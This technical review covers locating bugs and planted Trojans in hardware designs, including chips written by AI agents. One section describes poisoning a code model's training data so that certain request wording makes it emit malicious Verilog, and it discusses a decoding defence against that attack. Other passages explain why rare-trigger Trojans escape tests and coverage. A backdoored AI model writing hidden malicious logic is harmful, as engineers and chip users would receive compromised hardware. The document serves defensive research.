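The model began at the top level of the processor and reached a register that holds an instruction address. Either the incoming address or the signal that lets the register update could have caused the wrong value. The model checked the recorded values and found that the incoming address already matched the wrong jump target, so it traced the address. It found nothing wrong in the modules that fetch instructions, so it returned to the top level and searched the modules that execute them. The fault was in an `assign` block of the arithmetic unit.

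In this search, slicing removed about three-quarters of the processor, but what remained was still far too much to read. The recorded values then helped the model choose between paths that the slice did not rank by relevance.

### Results on the processor

Liu and colleagues planted 119 bugs in Ibex, each a small change of a common type that made the test program fail. They compared BluesFL with five other tools, including CirFix, Tarsel, Strider and Agentless. Strider, another slicing tool, narrows the slice by leaving out statements that did not run in the failing cycle. Agentless, a software tool, uses a language model to pick suspicious files and then reads them in full.

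The fifth tool, LiK, is a language model trained to find Verilog bugs. In *Location is Key*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave it a module's specification and code but no test results, and always told it that the code contained a faulty line. On modules of 35 to 175 lines, it named the faulty line in 93% of attempts. Its training and test bugs came from the same five patterns, such as a wrong operator or a wrong number.

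| Tool | Top-1 | Top-5 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CirFix | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strider | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tarsel, with the Ochiai formula | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tarsel, with its best formula | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| LiK | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Agentless | 13 | 16 | 16 |
| BluesFL | 24 | 28 | 28 |
| BluesFL without signal values | 13 | 24 | 26 |
| BluesFL without the slice | 5 | 6 | 6 |

BluesFL ranked the faulty block first for 20% of the bugs and in the top 10 for 24%. Liu and colleagues report a 242.9% improvement over the best earlier tool, but they calculate this against LiK, which found seven bugs. Agentless found 13, so the improvement over the strongest competitor in their table is 85%.

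CirFix and Strider return a set of blocks without ranking them, so Liu and colleagues gave each block an expected rank of half the size of the set. Under this rule, a set of more than 20 blocks cannot count towards the Top-10, even if it contains the fault. A slice of 357 blocks, for example, would have an expected rank of about 179. The zeros for both tools therefore show that their slices were too large to be useful as a final answer, but the slices may still have contained the faulty code.

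Slicing was still the most valuable part of BluesFL. When the researchers let the model search the code freely, the Top-1 count fell from 24 to five because the model spent its time on blocks that had played no part in the failure. Removing access to signal values hurt the ranking less, but the model read an average of 88 blocks per bug instead of 15, and the cost rose from $0.26 to $1.82.

Design size greatly affected LiK's result, which fell from 93% on small modules to 6% on Ibex, even though Liu and colleagues had given it the file that contained the bug. Part of the fall may be due to the specifications, which the researchers had to generate with another language model.

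### Newer models on smaller designs

The main BluesFL results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also from 2024, placed 30 bugs in the Top-1 and 33 in the Top-10 at about the same cost. Both models are old by late 2026. For about 70% of the bugs that BluesFL missed, the model stopped before it reached the faulty block. A model that searched for longer might do considerably better with the same slices.

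Later studies have used newer models, but on much smaller designs, and they mainly report how many bugs a tool repaired, which is an imperfect measure of localisation. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) warns against equating repair with localisation, because a tool can find the right lines and fail to fix them, or produce a patch that passes the available tests but breaks something else.

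*VeriPilot* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shortens the backward trace by using a trusted Python model of the design. It pairs the model's internal variables with signals in the Verilog and compares their values. The trace can stop when it reaches a signal with the correct value, whereas an ordinary slice has no basis for stopping there. The proposed pairs had a precision of 81%, compared with 56% when GPT-4o did the pairing alone.

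On 16 designs that GPT-4o had failed to repair unaided, this reduced the suspect code from 117 lines to 49 on average. The results varied widely, with six of 82 lines remaining in one design and 157 of 222 in a coffee-machine controller. The tool could remove little from circuits in which most signals affect one another, as with Weiser's matrix routine. The method also worked poorly on a counter that stored each decimal digit separately, because the Python model held the whole count in one variable and had no counterparts for the digits.

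The same study measured how much localisation helps a stronger model. On a set of bugs from NVIDIA's CVDP benchmark, GPT-5 repaired 74% without localisation and 83% when given the suspicious region. The gain was slightly larger for the older GPT-4o, which went from 57% to 69%.

*RTLDetective* (Javidnia, Zhang and Koushanfar, November 2026) works without trusted internal values. A small language model reads the specification and predicts what values certain internal signals should have had. The tool then reruns the failing test with those signals forced to the predicted values. If the failure disappears and no earlier check breaks, it accepts the prediction. It looks for the first signal whose value was wrong even though the signals feeding it were right.

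In version B, the model might predict that `sum` should be 5 in cycle 1. Forcing it to 5 makes the total correct in cycle 2. The inputs to `sum` were already correct, so the fault must be on line 11. As in delta debugging, the tool gets its evidence by changing something and rerunning the test, but here it changes a value instead of the code.

Using an open model with 30 billion parameters, RTLDetective repaired 61 of 81 functional bugs in 15 small designs, compared with 56 for the best competing tool using the same model. The localisation step accounted for 7.4 percentage points of the repair rate. None of these newer results shows how well a current model would find bugs in a design the size of Ibex.

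### Bugs that researchers can see

Apart from LiK, every tool described here needs a failing test, and even the bugs used to evaluate LiK all made a test fail. Benchmarks select for such bugs. For example, in *VeriBugBench*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2026) found 167,750 places in 45 open-source projects where they could introduce a small fault. They sampled these to create 7,358 faulty designs, then kept only the 2,608 (35%) that ran and produced a different output from the original.

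Some of the discarded changes did not run properly, others were probably harmless, and some were real faults that the tests had not exposed. The original tests for one memory circuit wrote to and read from the same address 100 times. After a language model added more varied tests, the number of visible faults rose from 22 to 31 out of 86.

Faults were also harder to see in larger designs. In a group of 23 compact designs averaging 35 lines, 45% of the faulty versions produced a visible difference, compared with 26% in a group of 11 projects averaging about 2,000 lines. Localisation is therefore harder in larger designs, both because a failing test leads back to more code and because a smaller share of faults makes a test fail.

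The bugs in these benchmarks are also small. Meng and colleagues changed one place at a time so that the correct answer would be clear, although they note that real repairs may involve several coordinated edits. *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (2026) similarly notes that earlier repair tools based on language models concentrated on single-line bugs.

The 13 real bugs in the Wit-HW study suggest that the size of a bug affects whether it can be located. The tool placed nine of them in the Top-10, and each of those differed from the correct code by three lines or fewer. The four it failed to locate differed by two, seven, 27 and 35 lines.

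## How AI authorship changes the problem, 2024 to 2026

Researchers created most of the bugs in these benchmarks by inserting them into correct designs, so they had a correct copy to compare against. A team that asks an AI system for a new chip has no such copy. The same system may also have written the tests, and the design may be far larger than the modules that localisation tools handle well.

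### Whole chips in days or weeks

*Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) describes an agent that divides a processor into components and writes the hardware code and tests for each one, while engineers guide the debugging. The agent in *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) needed less help and designed a complete processor in 12 hours, from a 219-word list of requirements to the final chip layout. A later version, described in *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), spent 80 hours on a language-model accelerator with 5,129 floating-point units.

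In August 2026, the start-up Architect Labs announced Redwood, another accelerator for AI models. Two people wrote the architectural specification, and in under two weeks the company's AI system generated all the RTL, test environments, formal checks, firmware and drivers. Every block reached more than 95% coverage. The company found no bugs in the first version it moved from simulation to an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

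Redwood runs language models on that FPGA, but it does not yet exist as a chip. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*, notes that the comparison with NVIDIA's product rests on a projection. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection".

The company's next design, Frostbite, was a general-purpose processor with a new instruction set. According to Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026), published in November, the company's agents had no existing design to start from. Frostbite delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional core on 25 test programs. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports an advantage of 3.83 times on the 15 programs the agents had not used for tuning, and adds that nobody has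 manufactured the chip yet.

Established suppliers are moving the same way. Synopsys, a major supplier of chip-design software, introduced its Autopilot platform in September 2026. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that the platform has seven specialised agents and that Synopsys planned to make it generally available by the end of the year.

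It is hard to tell how much code an engineer would have to search in these designs, because their developers mostly describe size in units other than lines of code. Krishna and colleagues put their accelerator at about 1.9 million lookup tables, the small configurable elements that an FPGA uses in place of gates. Much of that is repetition, since a version with one attention unit needs about 500,000 lookup tables and the full version has eight such units, which can all come from the same source code.

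In their March paper, Krishna and colleagues report that the agent had no particular trouble with existing codebases containing millions of lines of Verilog. By comparison, BluesFL ranked the faulty block first for only a fifth of the bugs in Ibex, which has 19,000 lines.

### An earlier version that worked

A design from scratch has no earlier version when its first tests run, so delta debugging has no passing version to start from.

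The agents leave a version history as they work. Architect Labs published a timeline of Frostbite that shows the branches its agents created. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directing AI agents took a system from empty repositories to a chip design submitted for manufacture in five weeks, with a first commit on 6 July 2026. If a later edit breaks something that used to work, an engineer can search such a history for the commit that broke it. But if a Trojan arrived in the same commit as the module around it, no version contains the module without the Trojan.

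Regenerating a whole design can also make delta debugging harder. Architect Labs says that any change to Redwood's specification leads to "fully regenerated" hardware within 48 hours. If the system also rewrites modules that the change did not affect, the old and new versions may differ almost everywhere. With thousands of changed lines that depend on one another, ddmin could need millions of tests, many of them on code that does not compile.

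A similar problem arises when an agent restructures a design. The agent in *Design Conductor 2.0* wrote two versions of an encryption core with quite different pipelines, one for an FPGA and one for a 7-nanometre manufacturing process. An engineer could compare their outputs, but comparing the code line by line would mostly turn up legitimate differences.

Delta debugging is easier to apply when an agent extends existing hardware. In another project by Verkor, the company behind Design Conductor, an engineer asked the agent to run an open-source network switch's existing tests and then add a feature to the switch. If the unmodified switch passes a test and the extended one fails it, ddmin can search the agent's edits for the cause.

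### A reference design

Verkor's first processor had no earlier version to compare against, but it uses the published RISC-V instruction set, so the agent could use Spike, an existing software model of RISC-V processors, as a reference. The agent ran test programs on both the processor and Spike and compared every register write.

Krishna and colleagues include the agent's notes on one mismatch. Spike, the reference model, wrote 0x3224 to register 2, while the new processor wrote 0x300c to register 5. The agent searched the recorded signals and traced the wrong value to an instruction that came just after a jump. The processor had fetched this instruction in advance and should have discarded it when the jump happened, but the discard logic was broken. As in BluesFL, comparison with the reference model revealed a wrong value and when it occurred, and the search went backwards from there.

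Other AI-written designs have references of varying quality:

| Design | Earlier working version | Outside check on its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Verkor's processor | none | Spike |
| Verkor's encryption core | none | a standard cryptography library and published test cases |
| Verkor's floating-point adder | none | NumPy, a numerical library |
| Verkor's language-model accelerator | none | existing software for the same algorithm |
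| Verkor's extended network switch | the original switch | the switch's existing tests |
| Redwood | none | the human-written specification and the AI models it runs |
| Frostbite | none | the known results of its test programs |

A design may match its reference model only approximately. The accelerator does much of its arithmetic in 16 bits, so its results differ slightly from those of the Python model. Krishna and colleagues could not ignore these differences, because any of them might have come from a bug. The agent had to trace each one to its cause, and most turned out to be reasonable trade-offs between accuracy and efficiency. Such differences weaken the oracle that slicing and delta debugging need, since a mismatch no longer necessarily means a failure.

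References are scarcer for Redwood and Frostbite. According to *Redwood* (2026), the company's paper on the accelerator, the AI system also generated the performance model. Engineers can still check the accelerator's answers independently by running the published language models on other hardware. Frostbite's instruction set is new, so it had no equivalent of Spike. TechSpot reports that the agents tested their changes against a fast software model of the whole chip. The test programs include standard calculations such as the SHA-256 hash, whose correct results are the same on any processor, but engineers can learn little from a correct hash about what each part of the chip should have done during the calculation.

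The 141-page early plan for Frostbite cannot fill that gap. The project deleted it after generating the first RTL because many of its numbers were wrong.

A human-written specification is often the only evidence of what someone intended. For Verkor's network switch, the engineer instructed the agent to look inside packets for the value 0xA11F3D00 and add up the contents of the packets that contain it. The resulting hardware compares an input with one fixed 32-bit value and behaves differently when they match, as lines 18 and 19 of version C do. A search for trigger-like code would have reason to flag both, but only the switch has written instructions asking for this behaviour.

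Specifications also leave some behavior unspecified. Under the same instructions, certain stored values are undefined after a reset, so no oracle can mark any particular value there as wrong.

### Independent tests

A prose specification has to become tests or assertions before a simulator can use it. When one AI system writes both the design and the tests, it can make the same mistake in both.

Suppose the specification for the running-total module says that the total should stop at its largest value instead of wrapping round to zero. An AI system that misses this requirement will write an adder that wraps, and then a test that expects it to wrap. The test passes, so neither slicing nor delta debugging has a failure to start from. A second author working from the same specification might have caught the requirement and written a test that the adder fails.

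The agent in *Design Conductor* wrote a test for each module and corrected the module until it passed. A misunderstanding shared by the module and its test could go undetected at that stage, but the later comparison with Spike could still expose it. Krishna and colleagues also noticed that the models sometimes reasoned about Verilog as if its lines ran in order, which could affect both designs and tests. In their project, this slowed work on the chip's timing but caused no functional errors.

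They expect design teams to do more verification work first, so that an agent receives a test of the whole design before it writes any RTL. This would restore some independence, at least if people or a different system wrote the test. Human review is harder to scale, and Krishna and colleagues call it the "major bottleneck" in their second paper.

*AI with Authority* describes formal proofs checked by a proof kernel, a small program that accepts only valid logical steps, so an engineer need not trust the proof's author, human or AI. The engineer still has to decide whether the proved statement is the right one, and that statement may not cover every function of the hardware. The 2026 survey *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* lists reliable ground truth and rigorous validation of AI-generated checks among the field's unresolved problems.

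### Covered lines and untried values

Redwood measured high coverage, more than 95%, using commercial tools as well as its own. The figure combines code coverage with functional coverage, which counts situations the test author listed in advance, such as a full buffer receiving another word. If one system wrote the design and the list, a situation it overlooked may be missing from both.

The remaining 5% could also hide a dozen planted lines in any block longer than 240 lines. The random tests for version C would reach three of its four branch outcomes, and coverage of 75% would stand out. If the same outcome were missed in a block with 100 branch outcomes, coverage would still be 99%.

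Tests with full code coverage can still miss faults, because a line can be right for some values and wrong for others. Verkor's accelerator had an accidental bug of this kind. Its exponentiation unit approximated a function with a polynomial, and the error was too large for some inputs. A single run could have covered all of the unit's arithmetic without exposing the bug. The agent replaced the approximation with a more accurate one.

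The number of possible inputs quickly becomes too large to test them all. The agent ran 918,000 tests on its floating-point adder, which takes two 32-bit numbers. The tests covered about one in 20 trillion of the 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs. The agent also ran about 100,000 random tests on the encryption core.

Such tests expose most accidental mistakes, because an error in an encryption step usually corrupts almost every result. But they would almost certainly miss a trigger that matches a single 128-bit value, like the one in AES-T1000.

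### How bad logic gets in

A fault in AI-written hardware may be an ordinary error by the model, such as a processor's failure to discard an instruction after a jump. Tests often expose such errors, but one that leaves the tested outputs correct can still be dangerous. *LeakyHDL* (Awal, Di Campli and colleagues, 2026) investigates security vulnerabilities in hardware code written by language models. These vulnerabilities can arise without a malicious author.

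An attacker who poisons a model's training data with harmful examples may teach it to write normal code for most requests and malicious code when a request contains certain wording. The engineer making the request can trigger this without knowing it. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against this attack on three open models with about 7 billion parameters each, using 212 short Verilog tasks.

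The defence relies on separating what the hardware must do from how the request describes it. A small language model first reduces the request to its functional requirements, such as "8-bit synchronous counter", and drops words about style or quality. The main model then scores every possible next piece of code twice, once from the full request and once from the reduced one. The method combines the scores like this:

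combined score = reduced score + w × (full score − reduced score)

w = e^(−βD)

D measures how far the two sets of scores differ, and β sets the strength of the defence, for which Yang and colleagues use 1.5. If the scores nearly agree, with D at 0.1, then w is 0.86 and the full request has most of the influence. If D is 2, w falls to 0.05, and the model relies almost entirely on the functional requirements. A large difference is suspicious because wording about style should not change the circuit much.

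Without the defence, the poisoned models produced the malicious code for about 89% of requests containing the trigger wording. With the defence, the average fell to 2.16% on one set of tasks and 1.39% on the other. A second table in the paper implies about 2.6% for the second set at the same setting, so the abstract's figure of "under 3%" is the safer summary. The share of tasks that the models solved correctly stayed about the same or rose.

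The researchers reduced the request further by ignoring the description and relying mainly on the module's name and ports. Attacks on one model then stopped succeeding, but the share of tasks it solved fell from 46% to 17%.

The defence assumes that the dangerous wording is not part of the functional requirements, so Yang and colleagues recommend following it with ordinary tests, formal verification and Trojan detection. The defence also runs before the code is generated, so it cannot help an engineer who already has a suspicious file.

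Their results also show that functional tests can miss poisoning. One model solved 42% of the tasks after clean training and 44% to 47% after poisoning. The malicious code in these experiments did not affect the module's outputs, so neither slicing from an output nor delta debugging would find it.

Harmful logic can also come from a person who misuses the tool, either by asking for it or by editing the generated code afterwards. Which evidence is useful depends on when the person acted. If they edited a finished file, reviewers can compare it with an earlier version, provided the project kept one. If they asked the agent for harmful logic, the request may still be in the agent's instructions. But if they put the behaviour into the specification, the code will match it, and reviewers will notice the problem only if they question the requirement.

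Neither the companies' accounts of these chips nor the laboratory study by Yang and colleagues documents a Trojan in a deployed AI-written chip. But deployment has barely begun. Redwood runs on an FPGA, and Frostbite exists only in simulation.

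## Localising the lines of a planted Trojan, 2017 to 2026

No Trojan is known from a deployed AI-written chip, so researchers test localisation tools on designs they have infected themselves, where they know exactly which gates or lines a tool should identify. The tools' scores are hard to compare because some tools need a trusted copy of the design, some need a security rule that the design has broken, and others need only the source code.

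### A trusted copy of the circuit

Farahmandi and colleagues developed their symbolic algebra method in 2017 for a company that designs a circuit itself and sends it to an outside firm for synthesis. The company trusts its original design and wants to know whether the firm added anything to the netlist it returned. The method's "specification" is the trusted circuit, not a written description of it.

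The method treats every signal as a variable that is either 0 or 1, and every gate as a polynomial:

| Gate | Output |
|---|---|
| NOT x | 1 − x |
| x AND y | xy |
| x OR y | x + y − xy |
| x XOR y | x + y − 2xy |

It then works as follows:

1. Divide the trusted circuit into regions. Each region computes one output of the circuit or the next value of one register, using only circuit inputs and stored values.
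2. Combine the gates in each region into one polynomial, which describes what the region should compute.
3. Find the same output or register in the untrusted netlist. Replace its signal with the polynomial of the gates that produce it, and repeat until only circuit inputs and stored values remain.
4. Subtract the expected polynomial. If the remainder is zero, the region is correct. If not, every gate in it is a suspect.
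5. Clear any suspect that also belongs to a correct region, and add any gate that no region uses.

A small example in the paper has eight gates, and one output, Z, should equal 1 − n₁B. The infected circuit leaves a remainder that factorises as:

−n₁AC(1 − n₂)(1 − B)

This is non-zero only when n₁, A and C are 1 and n₂ and B are 0, which is exactly when the Trojan changes the output. Two of the five gates in the faulty region also help to compute n₁ correctly, so the method rules them out. The other three are the trigger, the payload and one harmless gate.

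In version C of the running-total module, each bit of `total` should equal the matching bit of `acc`. The planted code instead sets it to the exclusive-or of the `acc` bit and `hit`, so the remainder is `hit` × (1 − 2 × the `acc` bit). This remainder is not always zero, because `hit`, a product of 32 terms, one for each bit of `data`, is 1 for the trigger value. The algebra therefore exposes the Trojan without a test that contains the trigger value. The adder, the reset logic and the `parity` gates belong to correct regions, so the only remaining suspect gates would be those built from lines 18 and 19.

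Farahmandi and colleagues tested the method on seven infected netlists from Trust-Hub. They also ran Formality, a commercial program that checks whether two versions of a circuit have the same function:

| Netlist | Gates | Trojan gates | Suspects, Formality | Suspects, symbolic algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS232-T1000 | 311 | 13 | 214 | 13 |
| RS232-T1100 | 310 | 12 | 213 | 14 |
| S15850-T100 | 2,456 | 27 | 710 | 27 |
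| S38417-T200 | 5,823 | 15 | 2,653 | 26 |
| S35932-T200 | 5,445 | 16 | 138 | 22 |
| S38584-T200 | 7,580 | 9 | 47 | 11 |
| Vga-lcd-T100 | 70,162 | 5 | none | 22 |

The algebraic method flagged 135 gates as suspects, including all 97 Trojan gates, which gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.72. The suspects made up between 0.03% and 4.5% of each circuit, although the paper's text gives the share as below 0.2%. Analysing the largest netlist took 39 seconds.

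Formality identifies outputs and registers that may differ, and every gate that feeds into them becomes a suspect, much as in a static slice. For S38417-T200, that produced a list of 2,653 gates, nearly half the circuit. The method reduced the list to 26 by proving other regions correct and clearing their gates.

Such a short list also makes it practical to search for a test that activates the Trojan. If two suspect gates have to be active together, 22 suspects give 231 pairs to try, compared with about 2.5 billion for all the gates in the largest netlist.

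Slicing from the outputs misses logic that affects no output, but step 5 adds unused gates to the suspects, and the method also flags extra registers as suspicious. So in principle it could detect a Trojan that only drains a battery, although all seven test Trojans changed the circuit's function.

Besides the trusted circuit, the method requires that engineers can match the registers in the two versions and that synthesis has not moved logic across a register. A team that receives its RTL from an AI system could use the method to check later steps against that RTL. But if the RTL itself contains the Trojan, both versions will have it and every remainder will be zero.

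### A broken security rule

An engineer without a trusted copy may still be able to write rules the hardware must obey, such as "a locked register keeps its value". If a run breaks one of these rules, the engineer has a failure to trace.

*Assertion-Based Trojan Localization Using Iterative Path Sensitization* (Srinivasan, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to find the Trojan behind such a failure. The method expresses each rule as an assertion and collects counterexamples, which are runs that make the assertion fail. From each counterexample it extracts the path that activated the Trojan and led to the failure, written as a set of conditions on signals over time. Negating those conditions forces the next search to find a different path. The Trojan is probably in the part that the failing paths share.

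If an engineer asserts that `total` always equals `acc` in version C, `acc` can have any value in a counterexample, but every counterexample must have `hit` equal to 1 and line 19 selecting `~acc`. These two conditions come from the two planted lines. Intersecting the dynamic slices of failing runs was less precise. It also kept lines 13, 14 and 15, because `total` depends on how `acc` got its value. The assertion compares `total` with `acc` directly, so how `acc` got its value doesn't matter.

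Srinivasan and colleagues tried their technique on several types of Trojan, including some from Trust-Hub, and report that it localises them with few false positives. The technique works only if someone has written an assertion that the Trojan violates. In version C, an assertion about `parity` would never fail.

Miftah, Kundu and colleagues, in *RTL-Spec*, combine slicing with spectrum-based localisation. They illustrate the method with a register that should keep its value while its lock signal, `lck`, is 1. The faulty line is `unlocked = !lck | debug`, which lets anyone in debug mode overwrite the locked register. Their tool processes this design in five steps:

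1. Start from the signals in the security rule and trace their dependences back to the module's input pins.
2. Slice the control flow to find the conditions under which the protected register can change.
3. Simulate the design, varying only the inputs that matter, and use the rule to mark each run as a pass or a fail.
4. Score the inputs by comparing the failing and passing runs, then use the dependences to turn these into scores for statements.
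5. Compare the scores within each block. If some statements stand out, report them as incorrect. If all the scores are equal, report that the block lacks a statement.

The scoring in step 4 adapts a software formula called Tarantula:

suspiciousness = (f / F) / (f / F + p / P)

In the software version, f is how many of the F failing tests ran a statement, and p is how many of the P passing tests ran it. A statement that ran in every failing test and half the passing ones scores 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. In hardware, many statements operate all the time, so Miftah and colleagues base their scores on input values instead. For the locked register, slicing cut the tests from 64 to 16. The tool then marked four of the 17 lines, three of which contributed to the flaw.

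The full evaluation used 14 security flaws in the Hack@DAC 2018 security competition's version of PULPissimo, an open-source system-on-chip. The flaws included a hard-coded password and a reset that unlocked protected settings. The tool ranked the faulty statement or block first for 12 flaws and second for the other two. Its precision was 100% for ten flaws, 75% for one, 62.5% for another, and 25% for the remaining two.

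These scores are less exact than they look. Six of the flaws were missing statements, which have no line to identify, so the tool got credit for naming the block where the statement should have been. One such result had 100% precision but covered two blocks with 18 statements. The scores also measure precision only within the faulty component, which other tools can identify, and not across the whole chip.

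More importantly for Trojans, the method needs runs that fail. If every run passes, Miftah and colleagues consider the design secure and stop. Random tests of version C would almost certainly all pass. They allow tests from other sources, including formal tools and concolic testing, which could supply the trigger value. But their 14 flaws were design weaknesses, not Trojans with rare triggers.

### Known kinds of Trojan

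Engineers who know what kind of Trojan to expect can look for its structure, as Piccolboni and colleagues did in RTL. Nader Tehrani and colleagues do this in netlists with a tool called LoRD, which they tested on designs from the 2025 Cadence contest. LoRD has a hand-written search rule for each of the contest's ten Trojan types, except two similar types that share one.

One type of Trojan resets the circuit when two particular values arrive in succession. To find it, LoRD searches for a group of storage elements that record the data from one bus. It follows the connections forward to a storage element that could control the reset, then traces back to the original bus, marking the gates on the path. This backward trace resembles a slice, but it has a known end point as well as a starting signal, so it can leave out the rest of the circuit.

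LoRD scored an average of 2.957 out of 3 on the infected netlists. Since a correct verdict was worth at most two points, it must have averaged at least 0.957 out of 1 for localisation. It processed all 60 hidden test designs, infected and clean, in under a minute.

This is far better than the BERT classifier from the same study, but the rules had a considerable advantage because the researchers wrote them after studying labelled examples of the ten types, and the hidden designs contained variants of the same ten. The score therefore shows that known Trojans can remain recognisable after synthesis, but not how well the approach would work on a type that nobody had described.

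### Asking a language model to read the code

A language model can read a Verilog file without a reference design, a failing test or a security rule. In *TrojanWhisper*, Faruque and colleagues had a model compare clean and infected designs from Trust-Hub and list the signs of a Trojan. These included suspicious counters and unusual comparisons for triggers, and altered output logic and abnormal assignments for payloads. The researchers then gave each model the list along with the design it had to examine.

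The 14 infected designs came from three clean ones: a memory controller of 52 lines, a serial-port module of 430 lines and an encryption core of 768 lines. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Llama found all 14 Trojans but also reported four that did not exist. It was correct on 72% of the lines it identified as triggers and 33% of those it identified as payloads.

All three models were therefore much better at identifying triggers than payloads. One likely reason is that a comparison with an arbitrary constant looks odd by itself, while a payload can be an ordinary assignment that is harmful only in context. In version C, the link between trigger and payload is easy to follow because line 19 reads the `hit` signal that line 18 computes. But the models received only the text and had to work out such dependences themselves.

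The study calls its two localisation scores "line coverage", but both measure precision. A model that flagged only one of ten payload lines and nothing else would score 100%.

To test whether the models had memorised published Trojans, the researchers rewrote the designs without changing their function. Gemini still detected all 14 and the other two models detected 12 each, but payload precision fell to between 20% and 33%. Current models may do better.

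### Training a classifier on 17,000 Trojans

Xiao and colleagues also work from the text alone. Their tool, TrojanLoC, uses a language model only to convert code into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and trains a separate classifier to recognise the embeddings of Trojans.

TrojanLoC uses language models with extra training on hardware code to compute one embedding for each whole module and one for each of its lines. A second network compresses each embedding to 128 numbers. One classifier, built from decision trees, then predicts whether the module contains a Trojan, and another classifies each line.

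For each line, the classifier also receives the embeddings of neighbouring lines. With one of the language models, this raised the F1 score for Trojan lines from 0.81 for single lines to 0.88 with a window of three lines. A window of five lines gave at most 0.89. Xiao and colleagues explain that a trigger and its payload usually sit close together, and that Trojans rarely extend more than five lines in either direction.

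Unlike a slice, which contains lines that depend on each other, the window contains adjacent lines of the file. The two often overlap in the infected modules that Xiao and colleagues used. In a larger design, a payload may read a signal that is set hundreds of lines away, and a five-line window would not include the signal's source.

To build their training data, Xiao and colleagues took about 4,000 working single-module designs from public code and teaching materials. They had GPT-4.1 write an infected version of each design for each of the four kinds of effect a Trojan can have. The resulting dataset, TrojanInS, contains more than 17,000 infected designs. A script removed comments and signal names that would have revealed the Trojans.

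The researchers used 80% of the modules for training and 20% for testing. The table compares TrojanLoC with two earlier detectors, GNN4TJ and TrojanSAINT, which analyse a circuit as a graph, and with GPT-4o, which the researchers simply asked whether each module contained a Trojan. The last row is for a program that answers "Trojan" every time:

| Detector | F1 for infected modules | F1 for clean modules |
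|---|---|---|
| GNN4TJ | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| TrojanSAINT | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| TrojanLoC | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Always "Trojan" | 0.89 | 0 |

About 80% of the modules are infected, so always answering "Trojan" gives a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.89, slightly better than TrojanSAINT's. TrojanLoC's 0.99 is therefore less remarkable than it sounds, but its score on the clean modules shows that it distinguishes the two classes.

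Most real designs contain far fewer infected modules. With one of the language models, TrojanLoC's precision and recall were both 0.99, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 4% of the clean modules. Modules in the dataset average about 111 lines, so a design of 20,000 lines would have about 180 of them. If one module contained a Trojan and the error rates stayed the same, TrojanLoC would probably flag it along with about seven clean modules. An engineer would have to read about 900 lines instead of 20,000.

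### An F1 score of 0.89 in a larger design

TrojanLoC's line-level scores need more careful interpretation. Its best F1 scores are 0.88 to 0.89 for Trojan lines and 0.96 for clean lines, and a reader can use them to estimate roughly what share of the lines belong to Trojans.

If the number of clean lines the classifier wrongly flags equals the number of Trojan lines it misses, that number is 11% or 12% of the Trojan lines and 4% of the clean ones. There must then be about three clean lines for every Trojan line, so about a quarter of all the lines carry the Trojan label.

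If infected modules are of average length, a typical one would have about 35 Trojan lines out of 111. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of Trojan lines as "sparse". The labelling may explain the discrepancy, because it marked anything that GPT-4.1 had added or altered, including supporting changes outside the trigger and payload.

A Trojan of a dozen lines in a large design is a very different target. The table applies the same error rates to 20,000 lines, first with a quarter of them planted and then with only 12:

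| | A quarter planted | 12 lines planted |
|---|---|---|
| Planted lines | 5,000 | 12 |
| Planted lines marked | 4,400 | about 11 |
| Clean lines marked | 600 | about 800 |
| Precision | 0.88 | 0.013 |
| F1 | 0.88 | 0.03 |

The classifier is equally good in both columns, but its F1 score drops sharply because there are many more clean lines that it can wrongly flag.

TrojanLoC can also rank lines by suspicion. Xiao and colleagues state that true Trojan lines "consistently appear within the top 3–5%", which would reduce manual review by more than a factor of ten. They give no table to support this claim, and it cannot be true of all the Trojan lines in their dataset. If a quarter of the lines belong to Trojans, the top 5% of lines can contain at most a fifth of the Trojan lines.

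The top 5% is five or six lines in an average module of 111 lines, but 1,000 lines in a design of 20,000. Even the top 3% of that design is 600 lines. If all 12 planted lines were in the top 5%, the engineer would still read about 82 harmless lines for each planted one. The 1,000 lines might also be scattered, so the engineer would have to read some of the surrounding code to understand them.

### What the classifier may have learned

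Each clean design in TrojanInS has four infected versions that share most of its code. Xiao and colleagues do not say whether they kept all five versions together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they assigned modules at random, a test module would have a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) of having at least one other version of the same design in the training data.

The classifier's training data could then include most of the test module's legitimate lines, labelled as clean. A line not in the training data would be more likely to belong to a Trojan. This would help the classifier in the test but not with a new design, so the published scores may be too high. Keeping related versions on the same side of the split would avoid the problem.

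The classifier may have learned partly to recognise GPT-4.1's style, because GPT-4.1 wrote all the Trojans, while the original designs came from public code and teaching materials. Removing comments and any revealing names would help to prevent this, but a model's style can also show in how it lays out code or builds a counter.

That matters particularly for AI-written hardware, because if a language model wrote the whole file, its style would appear in the legitimate lines as well as the planted ones. A classifier that relied on style might then flag much of the design or miss the Trojan. Xiao and colleagues did not test designs in which AI had written both the legitimate code and the Trojan.

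### An agent that simulates and proves

The text-based tools can only flag code as suspicious. *VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that can also test the code it flags. The assistant combines language models with a library of about 28,000 documents on hardware security, a simulator, a synthesis program and a formal verification tool.

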